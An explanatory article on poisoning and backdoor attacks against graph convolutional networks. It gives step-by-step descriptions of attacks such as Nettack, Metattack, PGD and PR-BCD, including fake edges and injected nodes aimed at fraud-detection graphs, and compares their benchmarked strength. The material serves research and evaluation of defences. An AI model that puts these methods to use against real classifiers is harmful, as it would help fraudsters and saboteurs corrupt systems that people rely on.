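# Backdoor and poisoning attacks on graph convolutional networks and how they are benchmarked

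## Graph convolutional networks and how their training data can be corrupted

A graph convolutional network (GCN) is a neural network for graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. It classifies each node by combining the node's own data with that of its neighbours. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) introduced the version that has become standard. GCNs are a type of graph neural network (GNN), a family of models used for tasks such as detecting fraud in transaction networks, making recommendations and predicting drug properties.

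This mixing also gives attackers a way to corrupt the model. Someone who can alter part of the graph before training can lower the finished model's accuracy (a poisoning attack) or plant a hidden pattern that later makes the model give an answer the attacker chose (a backdoor attack). Researchers have published dozens of such attacks since 2018, along with defences against them, but often under experimental conditions too different for the results to be compared. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) re-ran seven attacks under one protocol and found that the choice of target nodes and the training of the attacked model greatly affected how strong each attack appeared.

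### One layer, symbol by symbol

Cora, one of the most common test graphs, contains 2,708 machine-learning papers. Each paper is a node, and each citation is an edge, which Kipf and Welling treat as undirected. Each node has 1,433 features, which record which words occur in the paper, and a label, which is one of seven subject areas. For a graph with $N$ nodes, the $N \times N$ adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. The matrix $X$ stores the features, one row per node.

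A GCN layer turns one table of node data, $H$, into a new one, $H'$:

$$H' = \sigma\left(D^{-1/2}(A+I)D^{-1/2}HW\right)$$

- $H$ has one row of numbers per node. In the first layer it is simply $X$.
- $A+I$ is the adjacency matrix plus the identity matrix, which gives every node an edge to itself. Without it, the layer would throw away the node's own data.
- $D$ is a diagonal matrix. Its entry for node $v$, written $d_v$ here, is the number of $v$'s neighbours plus one, because the edge to itself counts.
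- $W$ is the matrix of weights, the only part of the formula that training adjusts. All nodes share it.
- $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

For a single node the same formula reads

$$h'_v = \sigma\left(\sum_{u} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_v d_u}}\, h_u W\right)$$

where $u$ runs over $v$ and its neighbours. A neighbour with many edges therefore counts for less than a neighbour with few. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*, print the formula with the self-edge missing from $D$. That version divides by zero for a node with no neighbours, and Kipf and Welling's is the one to follow.

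The usual model stacks two layers. Writing $\hat{A}$ for $D^{-1/2}(A+I)D^{-1/2}$, its output is

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat{A}XW_0)\,W_1\right)$$

where softmax turns each node's class scores into probabilities that add up to one. Each layer carries information one step along the edges, so the prediction for a node depends on everything within two steps of it and, apart from the weights, on nothing further away.

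Using a graph's edges can make node classification much more accurate. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), a two-layer GCN classified 79.8% of nodes correctly, compared with 55.9% for a two-layer network that ignored the edges. Zügner and Günnemann (2019) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* that an attacker can alter training graphs so that GCNs do worse than a simple baseline that ignores the edges.

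### One false edge, in numbers

Suppose there are two classes, red and blue, and a single layer without $\sigma$. After multiplication by $W$, each node carries a pair of raw scores (red, blue). The node of interest is truly red, but its own features are ambiguous and give (0.4, 0.6). It has two red neighbours with raw scores (0.7, 0.3), and each of them has two edges. Every $d$ is then 3, every weight in the sum is 1/3, and the node's final scores are

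- red: (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.60
- blue: (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.40

The neighbours have corrected the node's misleading features, and the prediction is red, as it should be.

Now an attacker adds an edge between the target and a clearly blue node, which has raw scores (0, 1) and already had two edges. The new edge raises $d$ to 4 for both nodes. The target's own data now has weight 1/4, each true neighbour has weight $1/\sqrt{12}$, about 0.289, and the false neighbour has weight $1/\sqrt{16}$, or 0.25. Red falls to 0.50 and blue rises to 0.57, so the prediction flips to blue.

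Add the same edge to a node with twenty red neighbours of the same kind, and the outcome is different:

| Target node | Scores before (red, blue) | Scores after (red, blue) | Red's lead before | Red's lead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbours | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.50, 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.07 |
| Twenty neighbours | 1.78, 0.78 | 1.74, 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The scores in the second row add up to more than one because the weights do, but only the comparison between red and blue matters. Flipping the classification of the node with twenty neighbours takes ten such edges.

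Experiments support the claim that high-degree nodes are harder to attack when few edges can be changed. Ngo and colleagues changed at most five edges per target and found that attacks on undefended models succeeded against high-degree nodes only 5% to 28% of the time. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, reported that their attack, Nettack, cut the share of correctly classified targets from 100% to 5% among nodes with a hundred or more neighbours. This doesn't contradict the first result, because they allowed two more changes than the target's degree, or 102 for a node with a hundred neighbours.

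The worked example holds $W$ fixed. If the false edge is present during training, $W$ changes too, and because all nodes share $W$, the damage can reach nodes far from the edge.

### Homophily

The false edge does harm because red nodes otherwise link mostly to red ones. This tendency of linked nodes to share a class or similar features is called homophily, and its opposite is heterophily. *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) measures homophily with the homophily ratio, the fraction of edges whose two ends have the same label. If edges fell at random among seven classes of equal size, the ratio would be about 1/7, or 0.14. Homophilous graphs have ratios well above the random level, and heterophilous graphs have ratios well below it. Citation networks such as Cora are homophilous, while predator–prey and romantic relationship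 networks are mostly heterophilous.

For homophilous graphs, Zhu and colleagues proved that an edge change helps the attacker only if it makes the graph less homophilous, by adding an edge between classes or removing one within a class. They also proved that changes to the target's own edges have more effect than changes further away. The proofs assume informative features, equal degrees near the training nodes, and a simplified two-layer network without the nonlinear step. Their experiments on real graphs are consistent with these results. A change that reduces homophily does not always help the attacker, since many edges between classes do no harm.

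In heterophilous graphs, whether an attacker gains by adding or reducing heterophily depends on node degree. If either the target or the node at the other end of the changed edge has few neighbours, the attacker still gains by adding heterophily. If both have many, the attacker gains by reducing it, because dissimilar neighbours normally indicate a node's class in these graphs. The success of a defence that deletes edges between dissimilar nodes therefore depends on the kind of graph, and the same seems true of some attacks. In the experiments of Ngo and colleagues, Nettack had the best average rank of seven attacks on three homophilous graphs (about 1.6) and the second worst on two heterophilous ones (5.48).

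### Few labels, and whether the test nodes are in the training graph

Node classifiers are usually trained on very few labels. Kipf and Welling used 20 per class, or 140 labels for the 2,708 nodes of Cora and 60 for the 19,717 nodes of PubMed, a citation graph of medical papers. The training loss sums errors over the labelled nodes only. The features and edges of the other nodes still enter the computation through $X$ and $\hat{A}$, so an attacker can disturb training without changing any labelled node.

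In the transductive setting, the test nodes are part of the training graph, but their labels are hidden. In the inductive setting, the test nodes join the graph only after training, for example when new customers join a bank's transaction network.

In graph classification, each example is a whole graph with one label, such as a molecule labeled toxic or non-toxic. The network computes a representation of every node as before, then combines these into one vector for the graph, for instance by averaging them. This last step is called the readout. Training and test examples don't share a graph, so an attacker poisons the training data by altering some of the training graphs or their labels.

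The transductive setting can make a model look robust when it is not. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) showed this with a deliberately trivial defence, which stores the clean training graph alongside any trained GNN and uses it at test time in place of whatever graph arrives. No change the attacker makes after training can affect any prediction, so accuracy stays at its clean level. The model is perfectly robust by the usual definition, even though it has not learned to resist attacks.

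Adversarial training means training a model on attacked versions of its data. Earlier studies had combined it with self-training, in which a first model guesses labels for the unlabelled nodes and a second model trains on the guesses. The first model makes these guesses from the clean graph, and they cover the test nodes, so information about the clean test nodes leaks into training. Gosch and colleagues found that this leak accounted for most of the robustness that earlier work had credited to adversarial training. With a more flexible GNN, they obtained almost constant accuracy on Cora under severe attack, because the model had in effect memorised which features went with which guessed label. *EvA* (2025), a later study of attacks, repeats the warning and reports transductive results only for completeness.

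Storing the training graph does not protect against poisoning, because the attacker has already changed the graph that is stored. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann argued in 2018 that poisoning is the natural threat in the transductive setting. The model trains on the same graph whose nodes it will classify, so an attacker who changes that graph changes the training data. A claim of robustness to attacks *after* training is much more convincing if it comes from an inductive test.

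### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model and leaves its weights as they were, while a poisoning attack changes the training data and therefore the weights the model learns. Ngo and colleagues measured both effects by testing the same graph changes on the trained model and again after retraining. Retraining on the altered graph clearly does not remove the attack's effect. With one changed edge per target, Nettack's misclassification rate (the share of attacked nodes that the model gets wrong) averaged 27.76% before retraining and 32.48% after it, across three homophilous graphs and four kinds of GNN. The difference was much smaller for a plain GCN on PubMed, where the rates were 33.73% and 34.13%.

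Backdoor attacks are a form of poisoning in which the damage stays out of sight until the attacker calls on it. Yang, Li and Li (2024), in *Graph Neural Backdoor*, describe three steps:

1. The attacker picks a fraction of the training examples and attaches a trigger to each, typically a small subgraph, a node or a feature pattern. In the basic form the attacker also changes their labels to a chosen target class.
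2. The owner trains the model on the mixture of poisoned and clean examples, and the model learns to associate the trigger with the target class.
3. At test time the attacker attaches the trigger to a new input.

The attacker wants a model $f$ such that $f(x) = y$ and $f(x + \Delta) = y_t$, where $x$ is a clean input with true label $y$, $\Delta$ is the trigger and $y_t$ is the target class. The first condition separates a backdoor from ordinary poisoning, because an owner who checks accuracy on clean data will find nothing wrong. On a single large graph, the trigger can influence only nodes within $K$ steps of it if the network has $K$ layers.

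Ordinary poisoning attacks are either targeted or untargeted. A targeted attack tries to make the model misclassify chosen nodes, such as a fraudulent account that the attacker wants classified as honest. For each target node, Nettack tries to raise the score of the best wrong class as far as possible above the score of the right one. An untargeted attack tries to lower the model's overall accuracy, regardless of which nodes are misclassified. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes the same distinction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It calls the two types "targeted poisoning" and "availability poisoning", and lists backdoor poisoning separately.

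The two goals also call for different limits on the attacker. For a targeted attack, a handful of edges per node is a natural budget. For an untargeted attack, researchers have usually capped the number of changes in the graph as a whole, and Gosch and colleagues object that this lets the attacker rewire some neighbourhoods completely. On the Cora-ML graph, a cap of 5% comes to 798 changes by their count, while the average node has 5.68 neighbours. (The figure of 798 fits the 7,981 edges of that graph only if each edge counts twice, once from either end.)

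An untargeted attack can be an evasion attack, because changing enough edges can spoil predictions across the whole graph even when the weights are fixed. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020) list several such attacks in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*. Dai and colleagues' claim that an untargeted attack has to be a poisoning attack, since evasion doesn't change the model's parameters, is therefore too strong.

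### Why poisoning is a two-level problem

An evasion attacker faces a fixed model and looks for the input that hurts it most. A poisoning attacker has no fixed model to work against. Each candidate change to the data produces a different model, and the attacker has to judge the change by how *that* model behaves. Formally, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\hat{G} \in \Phi(G)} L_{\text{atk}}\left(f_{\theta^*}(\hat{G})\right) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}\left(f_{\theta}(\hat{G})\right)$$

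Here $G$ is the clean graph, $\hat{G}$ is the altered graph, and $\Phi(G)$ is the set of altered graphs that the budget allows. The attacker's loss, $L_{\text{atk}}$, is low when the model makes the mistakes the attacker wants, and $L_{\text{train}}$ is the ordinary training loss. At the outer level, the attacker chooses the data, and at the inner level, the victim trains the model on that data to get the parameters $\theta^*$. If $G$ replaces $\hat{G}$ in the inner level only, the formula describes evasion, where the model is trained on the clean graph and then applied to the altered one.

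An attacker cannot feasibly test every possible set of edge changes. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes, and for each pair the attacker can add an edge or remove the existing one. There are therefore roughly $5.5 \times 10^{30}$ ways to make five changes, and testing each would require a separate training run. Gradient descent, the standard tool for such searches, does not apply directly either, because it makes tiny adjustments and an edge is either present or absent.

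The attacker also often lacks the true labels of the unlabelled nodes, which are the nodes the attack is meant to make the model misclassify. Zügner and Günnemann tried two substitutes. The attacker can maximise the loss on the labelled training nodes, on the reasoning that a model that fits even those badly will do badly on other nodes. Or the attacker can train a model on the clean data, treat its predictions for the unlabelled nodes as true labels, and maximise the loss on those nodes.

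### Surrogate models

Most attackers in this literature also have no access to the victim model. They train a substitute, called a surrogate model, design the changes against it, and rely on those changes to do similar harm to the victim model.

Nettack plans its attack on a simplified surrogate model. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann removed the ReLU from the two-layer GCN, so the two weight matrices merge into one, $W$, and the class scores become $\hat{A}^2XW$. Nettack trains this surrogate once, on the clean graph, and keeps $W$ fixed while it searches, which reduces the two-level problem to one level. At each step, it finds the edge or feature whose change moves the target's row of $\hat{A}^2XW$ furthest in the wrong direction, makes that change, and repeats until the budget runs out. Changing a single edge affects few entries of $\hat{A}^2$, so Nettack can update each entry exactly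 in constant time, without gradients. The victim model trains on the altered graph only after the search. It still misclassified almost every directly attacked target, which suggests that using the simplified surrogate makes the attack little less effective, at least when the victim is also a GCN.

Zügner and Günnemann used the same kind of surrogate in their later untargeted attack, but returned to the two-level problem and computed how changing each edge would affect the surrogate through its training.

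Such attacks transfer better when the surrogate model resembles the victim. Ngo and colleagues tested PR-BCD, an attack built for large graphs, with a GCN as the surrogate. When the victim was also a GCN, PR-BCD beat Nettack in 10 of 15 settings on homophilous graphs. Against three other architectures, it no longer outperformed even FGA, an early gradient attack. Success against one architecture is therefore weak evidence of success against another, and a benchmark that uses GCNs as both surrogate and victim makes attacks look more effective than they are against other architectures.

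### What the attacker knows

*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) classifies attacks by when they happen, whom they target, and what the attacker knows. The attacker's knowledge is usually divided into three grades.

A *white-box* attacker knows the model's parameters, the graph and the labels. Yang and colleagues give the example of a malicious contractor hired to train the model. The final parameters don't exist before training, so a white-box poisoner instead knows or controls the architecture and the training procedure.

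A *grey-box* attacker has partial knowledge, typically the training graph and its labels but not the model's parameters, which is enough to train a surrogate model. One example is a partner in a joint project who shares the data but never sees the finished model.

In the *black-box* case, the attacker has no access to the model's parameters or the training labels. Jin and colleagues still allow the attacker to see the graph and its features, query the model and read its answers. For example, the attacker could be an outsider who submits molecules to an online service that predicts drug properties.

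Authors use these terms inconsistently. Jin et al. and Ngo et al. call Nettack a grey-box attack, but Dai et al. call it black-box because they apply that term to any attack without access to the parameters. Zügner and Günnemann correctly describe their attack as needing no knowledge of the target classifier, but their attacker does see the training labels and, by default, the whole graph. Someone comparing two "black-box" results should check whether each attacker had access to the parameters, architecture and labels, and how much of the graph it could see.

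Someone who doesn't work for a social network is unlikely to see its whole graph. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann tested Nettack with only the part of the Cora graph nearest to the target. When the attacker could change the target's own edges, 10% of the graph was enough to do significant damage. In what they call an influencer attack, where the attacker can only change other nodes, it took 75% of the graph and more changes. Assuming full knowledge of the graph therefore matters much more for influencer attacks than for direct ones, where it makes little difference.

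### What the attacker may change

*Edges* are the most studied target. Jin and colleagues give the example of fraudsters who fake connections to customers with high credit scores so that a GNN-based scoring system classes them with those customers. Attackers may find it easy to change their own edges, but they might have to hijack other people's accounts to change those people's edges.

*Features* are usually easiest to change on nodes the attacker controls. A spammer can reword a profile, or a researcher can reword an abstract, so that its words resemble those of another class. In Nettack's tests, changing features alone moved the surrogate's scores less than changing edges alone, and changing both worked best.

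*Labels* come from people, who can falsify them. A paid annotator can return false labels, and where user reports serve as labels, a group of users can agree to report honest accounts as fraudulent. With 20 labels per class, each false one makes up 5% of that class's training labels.

*Added nodes* correspond to fake accounts. Dai and colleagues consider adding nodes more practical than altering the existing graph, because opening new accounts on a shopping site is much easier than hacking old ones. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) similarly argues that changing existing edges and features requires permissions an attacker may not have, and that large-scale changes can set off alarms. The advantage depends on the network, because a fake account influences nobody until it has an edge to a real one. The attacker can create that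 edge alone on a site where anyone can follow anyone, but needs a real user to accept the request on a site where both sides must agree.

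## Choosing poisoning attacks that change edges or add nodes

The choice of attack depends first on the attacker's goal. Nettack, from 2018, makes a model misclassify chosen nodes, while Metattack, from 2019, lowers the model's accuracy across the whole graph. Both are slow or impossible to run on large graphs, and several later attacks were designed to solve this problem.

### Nettack

Nettack tries to push the target's classification margin, which is the model's score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class, as far below zero as the budget allows. On its linear surrogate, this means maximising

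$$L_s = \max_{c \neq c_{\text{old}}} [\hat{A}^2XW]_{v,c} - [\hat{A}^2XW]_{v,c_{\text{old}}}$$

where $v$ is the target and $c_{\text{old}}$ is its original class. The search that Zügner and colleagues designed keeps $W$ fixed and repeats four steps until the budget runs out:

1. List the edges and features that the attacker may change.
2. For each permitted edge change, compute the value $L_s$ would have afterwards.
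3. For each permitted feature change, read the effect off a gradient. Changing feature $i$ of node $u$ moves $L_s$ by $[\hat{A}^2]_{vu}(W_{i,c} - W_{i,c_{\text{old}}})$, up or down. This is exact as long as $c$ remains the leading wrong class.
4. Make the change with the highest score, whether edge or feature.

The budget counts edges and features together. An added edge is one change, and so is one word added to a paper's features.

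Zügner and colleagues argued that a budget alone doesn't keep the altered graph looking natural, so they added two tests. One concerns node degrees. In many real networks, the number of nodes with $x$ edges falls off roughly as $x^{-\alpha}$, a pattern known as a power law. The test fits a power law to the original degrees, another to the altered degrees and a third to both lists pooled. It then compares how well they fit:

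$$\Lambda = 2\,(l_{\text{original}} + l_{\text{altered}} - l_{\text{pooled}})$$

Each $l$ is a log-likelihood, which measures how probable the fitted curve makes the observed degrees. If one curve fits both lists as well as two separate curves do, $\Lambda$ is close to zero. Nettack rejects any edge change that would bring $\Lambda$ to about 0.004 or more. This is much stricter than a conventional test at the 5% level, which rejects only above 3.84. Even two lists drawn from the same power law would exceed 0.004 about 95% of the time. The paper prints a plus sign before the sum of log-degrees where a decaying power law needs a minus, so anyone who reimplements the test should derive the log-likelihood themselves.

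The other test limits changes to a node's features. The attacker may always delete a word from a node, but may add one only if it already occurs elsewhere in the data alongside enough of the node's existing words. The test gives little weight to existing words that appear with almost every other word.

Passing the degree test is weak evidence that an attack would go unnoticed, because the test ignores which classes an edge connects. Zügner and Günnemann applied the same test to Metattack and found that the test did not significantly limit the attack's damage.

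The search time grows in proportion to the number of changes and the number of nodes the attacker controls. Each step may have to check an edge from each of these nodes to every other node in the graph. In the tests by Ngo and colleagues, one change for each of 50 targets took about 20 seconds on Cora and 7 minutes on PubMed. On OGB-arXiv, a citation graph of 169,343 computer science papers, a single target took about 21 minutes, or more than 17 hours for 50.

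Nettack belongs in any targeted comparison on a homophilous graph up to the size of PubMed, but it is a poor choice as the only attack on heterophilous graphs.

### Metattack

Metattack is the untargeted attack in which Zügner and Günnemann followed each edge's effect through the surrogate's training.

Suppose the surrogate trains by $T$ steps of gradient descent, $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t, A)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The final weights $\theta_T$ are then a function of the adjacency matrix $A$, and the attacker can differentiate through the whole of training. Let $L_{\text{self}}$ be the loss on the unlabelled nodes, measured against labels that the attacker has guessed with a clean model. Its full derivative, the meta-gradient, is

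$$\frac{dL_{\text{self}}}{dA} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{self}}}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial L_{\text{self}}}{\partial \theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}$$

The first term is an edge's direct effect on a trained model's predictions, and it is all an evasion attacker needs. The second term is the edge's indirect effect through changes to the model's weights.

Each round of the attack changes one edge:

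1. Start the surrogate from new random weights and train it on the current graph, for 100 steps in the original experiments.
2. Work backwards through those steps to get the meta-gradient for every pair of nodes.
3. Reverse the sign for pairs that already have an edge, because there the only possible change is to remove it.
4. Change the pair with the highest value among those that the constraints allow.

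The budget is a share of the graph's edges, usually 5%, which is about 400 edges on Cora-ML, a variant of Cora. The attack must not leave any node without edges.

In 2019, Zügner and Günnemann reported that changing 5% of edges raised a GCN's misclassification rate on unlabelled nodes from 16.6% to 24.5% on Cora-ML. The rate rose from 28.5% to 34.6% on CiteSeer, another citation graph, and from 6.4% to 22.5% on PolBlogs, a network of political blogs. When they dropped the second term of the derivative, which follows each edge's effect through training, the rate on Cora-ML reached only 17.2%, so that term accounts for nearly all of the attack's strength there. Guessing the labels seems to weaken the attack little on the citation graphs. A version that used the true labels did no better on Cora-ML or CiteSeer, although it reached 25.6% on PolBlogs.

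Poisoning a graph's edges lowers accuracy mainly by corrupting the weights a model learns from that graph. After an attack changed 25% of Cora-ML's edges, a model trained on the clean graph classified 85% of nodes correctly on the clean graph and 83% on the poisoned one. A model trained on the poisoned graph classified only 52% correctly, even on the clean graph. An owner who finds and removes the false edges after training therefore also has to retrain the model.

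About 71% of Metattack's changes on Cora-ML added an edge between nodes of different classes, and another 15% removed an edge between nodes of the same class. This pattern is expected from the theory of homophily, but it doesn't fully explain the damage. A baseline called DICE ("delete internally, connect externally") uses the true labels to make random changes of only these two kinds, and it raised the misclassification rate only to 18.0%. Zügner and Günnemann did not determine what makes Metattack's edge changes so harmful.

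Metattack needs a lot of computation and memory because it retrains the surrogate for every changed edge, stores every training step and computes a value for every pair of nodes. Zügner and Günnemann also tested two approximations that sum simpler gradients during training and don't need the stored steps. The better one reached 21.8% on Cora-ML, and the approach worked on a graph of about 20,000 nodes. Shortening the surrogate's training to 10 steps is riskier because it sometimes weakened the attack significantly.

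An evaluator should include Metattack whenever a claim concerns a model's overall accuracy after poisoning. The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues covers only targeted attacks, so it does not rank Metattack.

### FGA and PGD

The fast gradient attack (FGA), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the simplest gradient method. The attacker trains a GCN surrogate and computes the gradient of the target's loss with respect to every entry of the adjacency matrix. They then change the edge that would increase the loss most according to the gradient, and repeat this until the edge budget runs out.

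FGA only estimates the effect of changing an edge, because an edge can't change gradually, whereas Nettack computes the actual result of each change on its surrogate. But FGA is fast. Ngo and colleagues made one change for each of 50 targets in 0.36 seconds on Cora and 14 seconds on PubMed. FGA is limited by memory because it stores the full adjacency matrix, including zeros. For OGB-arXiv that is 28.7 billion entries, or about 115 gigabytes at four bytes each, and FGA could not run. There is little reason to leave FGA out when the matrix fits in memory, especially if the graph is heterophilous.

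Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Xu and colleagues applied to graphs in 2019, plans all its changes together. It gives every pair of nodes a number between 0 and 1, the probability of changing that pair, and stores these in a matrix $P$. The method then alternates between two operations:

1. Adjust all the probabilities by a small gradient step that raises the attacker's objective.
2. Project them back into the budget, which means making the smallest adjustment that keeps every number between 0 and 1 and their sum no greater than the budget $\Delta$.

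At the end, the attacker draws several random sets of changes from these probabilities and keeps the one that does the most harm.

Suppose the budget is one edge and a gradient step has left three candidate edge changes at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, which add up to 1.6. The projection subtracts 0.2 from each, giving 0.6, 0.4 and 0. A random draw then contains exactly one change 52% of the time, and none or two 24% of the time each. The budget holds only on average, so an evaluator should check that the code discards draws that exceed it.

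PGD updates a number for every pair of nodes at every step. Attacking 50 targets on PubMed took more than an hour, and PGD ran out of memory on OGB-arXiv. It also ranked below FGA on both kinds of graph in the targeted tests by Ngo and colleagues. PGD is more useful for checking faster versions of the same method, or when the budget covers the whole graph and the changes need to be chosen together.

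In its basic form, PGD attacks a trained model. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, by Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, includes a poisoning version called Meta-PGD, and *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) adapts the more scalable PR-BCD to poisoning in the same way.

The benchmark's poisoning results come from graph changes planned against a fixed surrogate model, so an attack that accounted for the victim model's training might do more harm.

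### PR-BCD and SGA, for larger graphs

Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues introduced PR-BCD (projected randomized block coordinate descent) in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021). It has the same objective and budget as PGD but works on only a random sample of node pairs, called a block, at any one time:

1. Draw a block of $b$ pairs and give each a probability of change.
2. Take a gradient step on these pairs alone and project them back into the budget.
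3. Keep the promising pairs and replace the rest with new random ones.
4. After many rounds, draw several sets of changes and return the most harmful.

The overhead now depends on the block size, which the user sets, rather than on the square of the number of nodes. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023), Mujkanovic and colleagues ran the attack on OGB-arXiv with a block of one million node pairs, using 200 rounds with resampling and then 50 with the best block fixed. The graph has about 14.3 billion possible pairs, so even 200 entirely new blocks would cover only 1.4% of them.

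Geisler and colleagues argue that an effective attack doesn't need to consider every edge. On small graphs, PR-BCD did about as well as the version that covers all pairs, over a wide range of block sizes. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, so a benchmark should report the block size and try more than one. They also propose a greedy variant, GR-BCD, which changes the pairs with the largest gradients at each step, so it meets the budget exactly.

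PR-BCD saves time over PGD only on fairly large graphs. With one change for each of 50 targets, it was slower on Cora (159 seconds against 111) but almost 24 times faster on PubMed.

Poisoning versions are harder to scale because the attacker also has to differentiate through training. Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest using few training steps on larger graphs. Zügner and Günnemann's result with 10 steps is a reason to check on a small graph first that the attack still works with fewer steps.

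SGA (simplified gradient-based attack), which Li and colleagues proposed in 2020, reduces computation in a different way. It uses a linear surrogate like Nettack's and searches only a small subgraph around the target, so the size of the whole graph hardly affects the search. It again aims to make the model misclassify one node by changing a limited number of edges. Attacking fifty targets took 17 seconds on Cora and 18 on PubMed.

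PR-BCD and SGA both belong in any comparison on a graph with more than about 100,000 nodes. PR-BCD can also run untargeted attacks. SGA can only attack chosen targets, but it did much better than PR-BCD on OGB-arXiv.

### GOttack and NIPA

GOttack (Alom, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the kind of search Nettack performs. It groups nodes by their orbits, the positions they occupy in small subgraphs, such as the middle or end of a three-node path. It then uses these groups to pick promising edges and scores only those on a GCN surrogate. It has the same targeted objective as Nettack, and its budget limits the number of edges it can change.

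With one change per target, the attack took 8 seconds on Cora and 154 seconds on PubMed, roughly 40% of Nettack's time. It is a reasonable substitute when Nettack is a little too slow, but it still takes about 10 minutes per target on OGB-arXiv, so it does not scale to large graphs. These figures come from a benchmark that all four of the attack's inventors worked on.

NIPA (node injection poisoning attack), which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds fake nodes without changing the existing edges. According to Jin and colleagues, the attacker first adds nodes with no edges, then repeatedly connects one of them to another node and gives it a label. The attacker makes these choices using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring. The goal is to lower overall accuracy while keeping the graph statistically similar to the original.

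NIPA suits a threat model in which the attacker can open accounts but can't alter existing ones that belong to others. Its budget should include the number of fake nodes, how many edges each may have, and how many of these nodes enter training with labels. The labels are a strong assumption, because a fake account on a real platform wouldn't normally have a label that the platform's owner trusts. The attack probably also takes a lot of computation, since reinforcement learning needs many trials. Ngo and colleagues didn't test NIPA.

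### L1D-RND, a nearly random baseline

Ngo and colleagues designed L1D-RND as a deliberately simple attack, with no surrogate, gradients or labels. For each change to a target's edges, it tosses a coin:

- To add an edge, it draws a random sample of nodes that are not yet neighbours of the target and connects the target to the one with the highest degree.
- To remove an edge, it draws a random sample of the target's original neighbours and cuts the edge to the one with the highest influence score. This score is the sum of the absolute feature values of the neighbour and the nodes around it, known as an L1 norm.

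The budget is the same number of edges per target as for the other attacks. On Cora, 50 targets took 0.17 seconds. (The benchmark's appendix at one point gives L1D-RND a time of 17 to 19 seconds, but those figures belong to SGA.)

L1D-RND, which prefers high-degree nodes, beat purely random edge changes in 84% of the settings Ngo and colleagues tried, across undefended and defended models. With a single change on Cora against a GCN, it gained almost nothing, reaching 15.47% after retraining compared with 15.33% for random changes. This is probably because a GCN gives less weight to neighbours with many edges.

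### How the attacks rank on undefended models

The table below gives misclassification rates for a victim GCN retrained after one edge change per target. Squirrel is a heterophilous graph of 5,201 Wikipedia pages. The last two columns average Ngo and colleagues' poisoning ranks for budgets of one to five edges, where 1 is the strongest attack and 7 the weakest. The homophilous average covers Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed with four victim architectures. The heterophilous average covers Squirrel with two architectures and Chameleon, a similar Wikipedia graph, with three.

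| Attack | Cora | Squirrel | Average rank, homophilous | Average rank, heterophilous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 33.47% | 2.80% | 1.65 | 7.00 |
| FGA | 30.00% | 63.87% | 2.73 | 1.76 |
| GOttack | 33.33% | 13.60% | 3.23 | 5.92 |
| PR-BCD | 32.80% | 70.27% | 4.08 | 2.68 |
| SGA | 29.33% | 53.47% | 4.15 | 4.08 |
| PGD | 31.73% | 52.27% | 5.50 | 3.24 |
| L1D-RND | 15.47% | 34.67% | 6.65 | 3.32 |

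With a single edge on Cora, the six optimised attacks can't be reliably ranked, because their rates lie within about four points of each other and the standard deviations across runs range from 3.6 to 7.2 points. Nettack leads on homophilous graphs because it performs consistently across architectures and at larger budgets. With five edges on Cora against GIN, a GNN that sums the data from each node's neighbours, Nettack reached a rate of 71.87% and PGD reached 54.80%.

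Nettack's performance drops on heterophilous graphs by much more than the variation between runs. The average rank of 5.48 in Ngo and colleagues' text understates this drop, because their tables rank Nettack last at every budget and against every victim in the poisoning tests. The text also misattributes GOttack's rank of 3.23 on homophilous graphs to FGA.

It is unclear why Nettack does so badly on heterophilous graphs. Its GCN surrogate can't be the only cause, because FGA, PGD and PR-BCD also use one and do well on these graphs. GOttack scores edges in much the same way as Nettack and does almost as badly, so the cause may be how the two choose edges. Resisting Nettack on a heterophilous graph is very weak evidence that a model is robust, and FGA and PR-BCD are much better choices for testing it there.

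On OGB-arXiv, only SGA, PR-BCD and L1D-RND finished within the limit of 120 hours. These results come from one split of the data and three runs, so they are less certain than the others. After retraining, the misclassification rates were:

| Attack | GCN, one edge | GCN, five edges | GraphSAGE, one edge | GraphSAGE, five edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 36.67% | 58.67% | 40.00% | 74.67% |
| PR-BCD | 22.00% | 39.33% | 17.33% | 26.00% |
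| L1D-RND | 17.33% | 38.67% | 17.33% | 34.67% |

PR-BCD barely beat the baseline against a GCN and often did worse than the baseline against GraphSAGE, another GNN architecture. The surrogate was a GCN in both cases, so poor transfer probably explains part of this. The block size may also have contributed, given its influence on large graphs.

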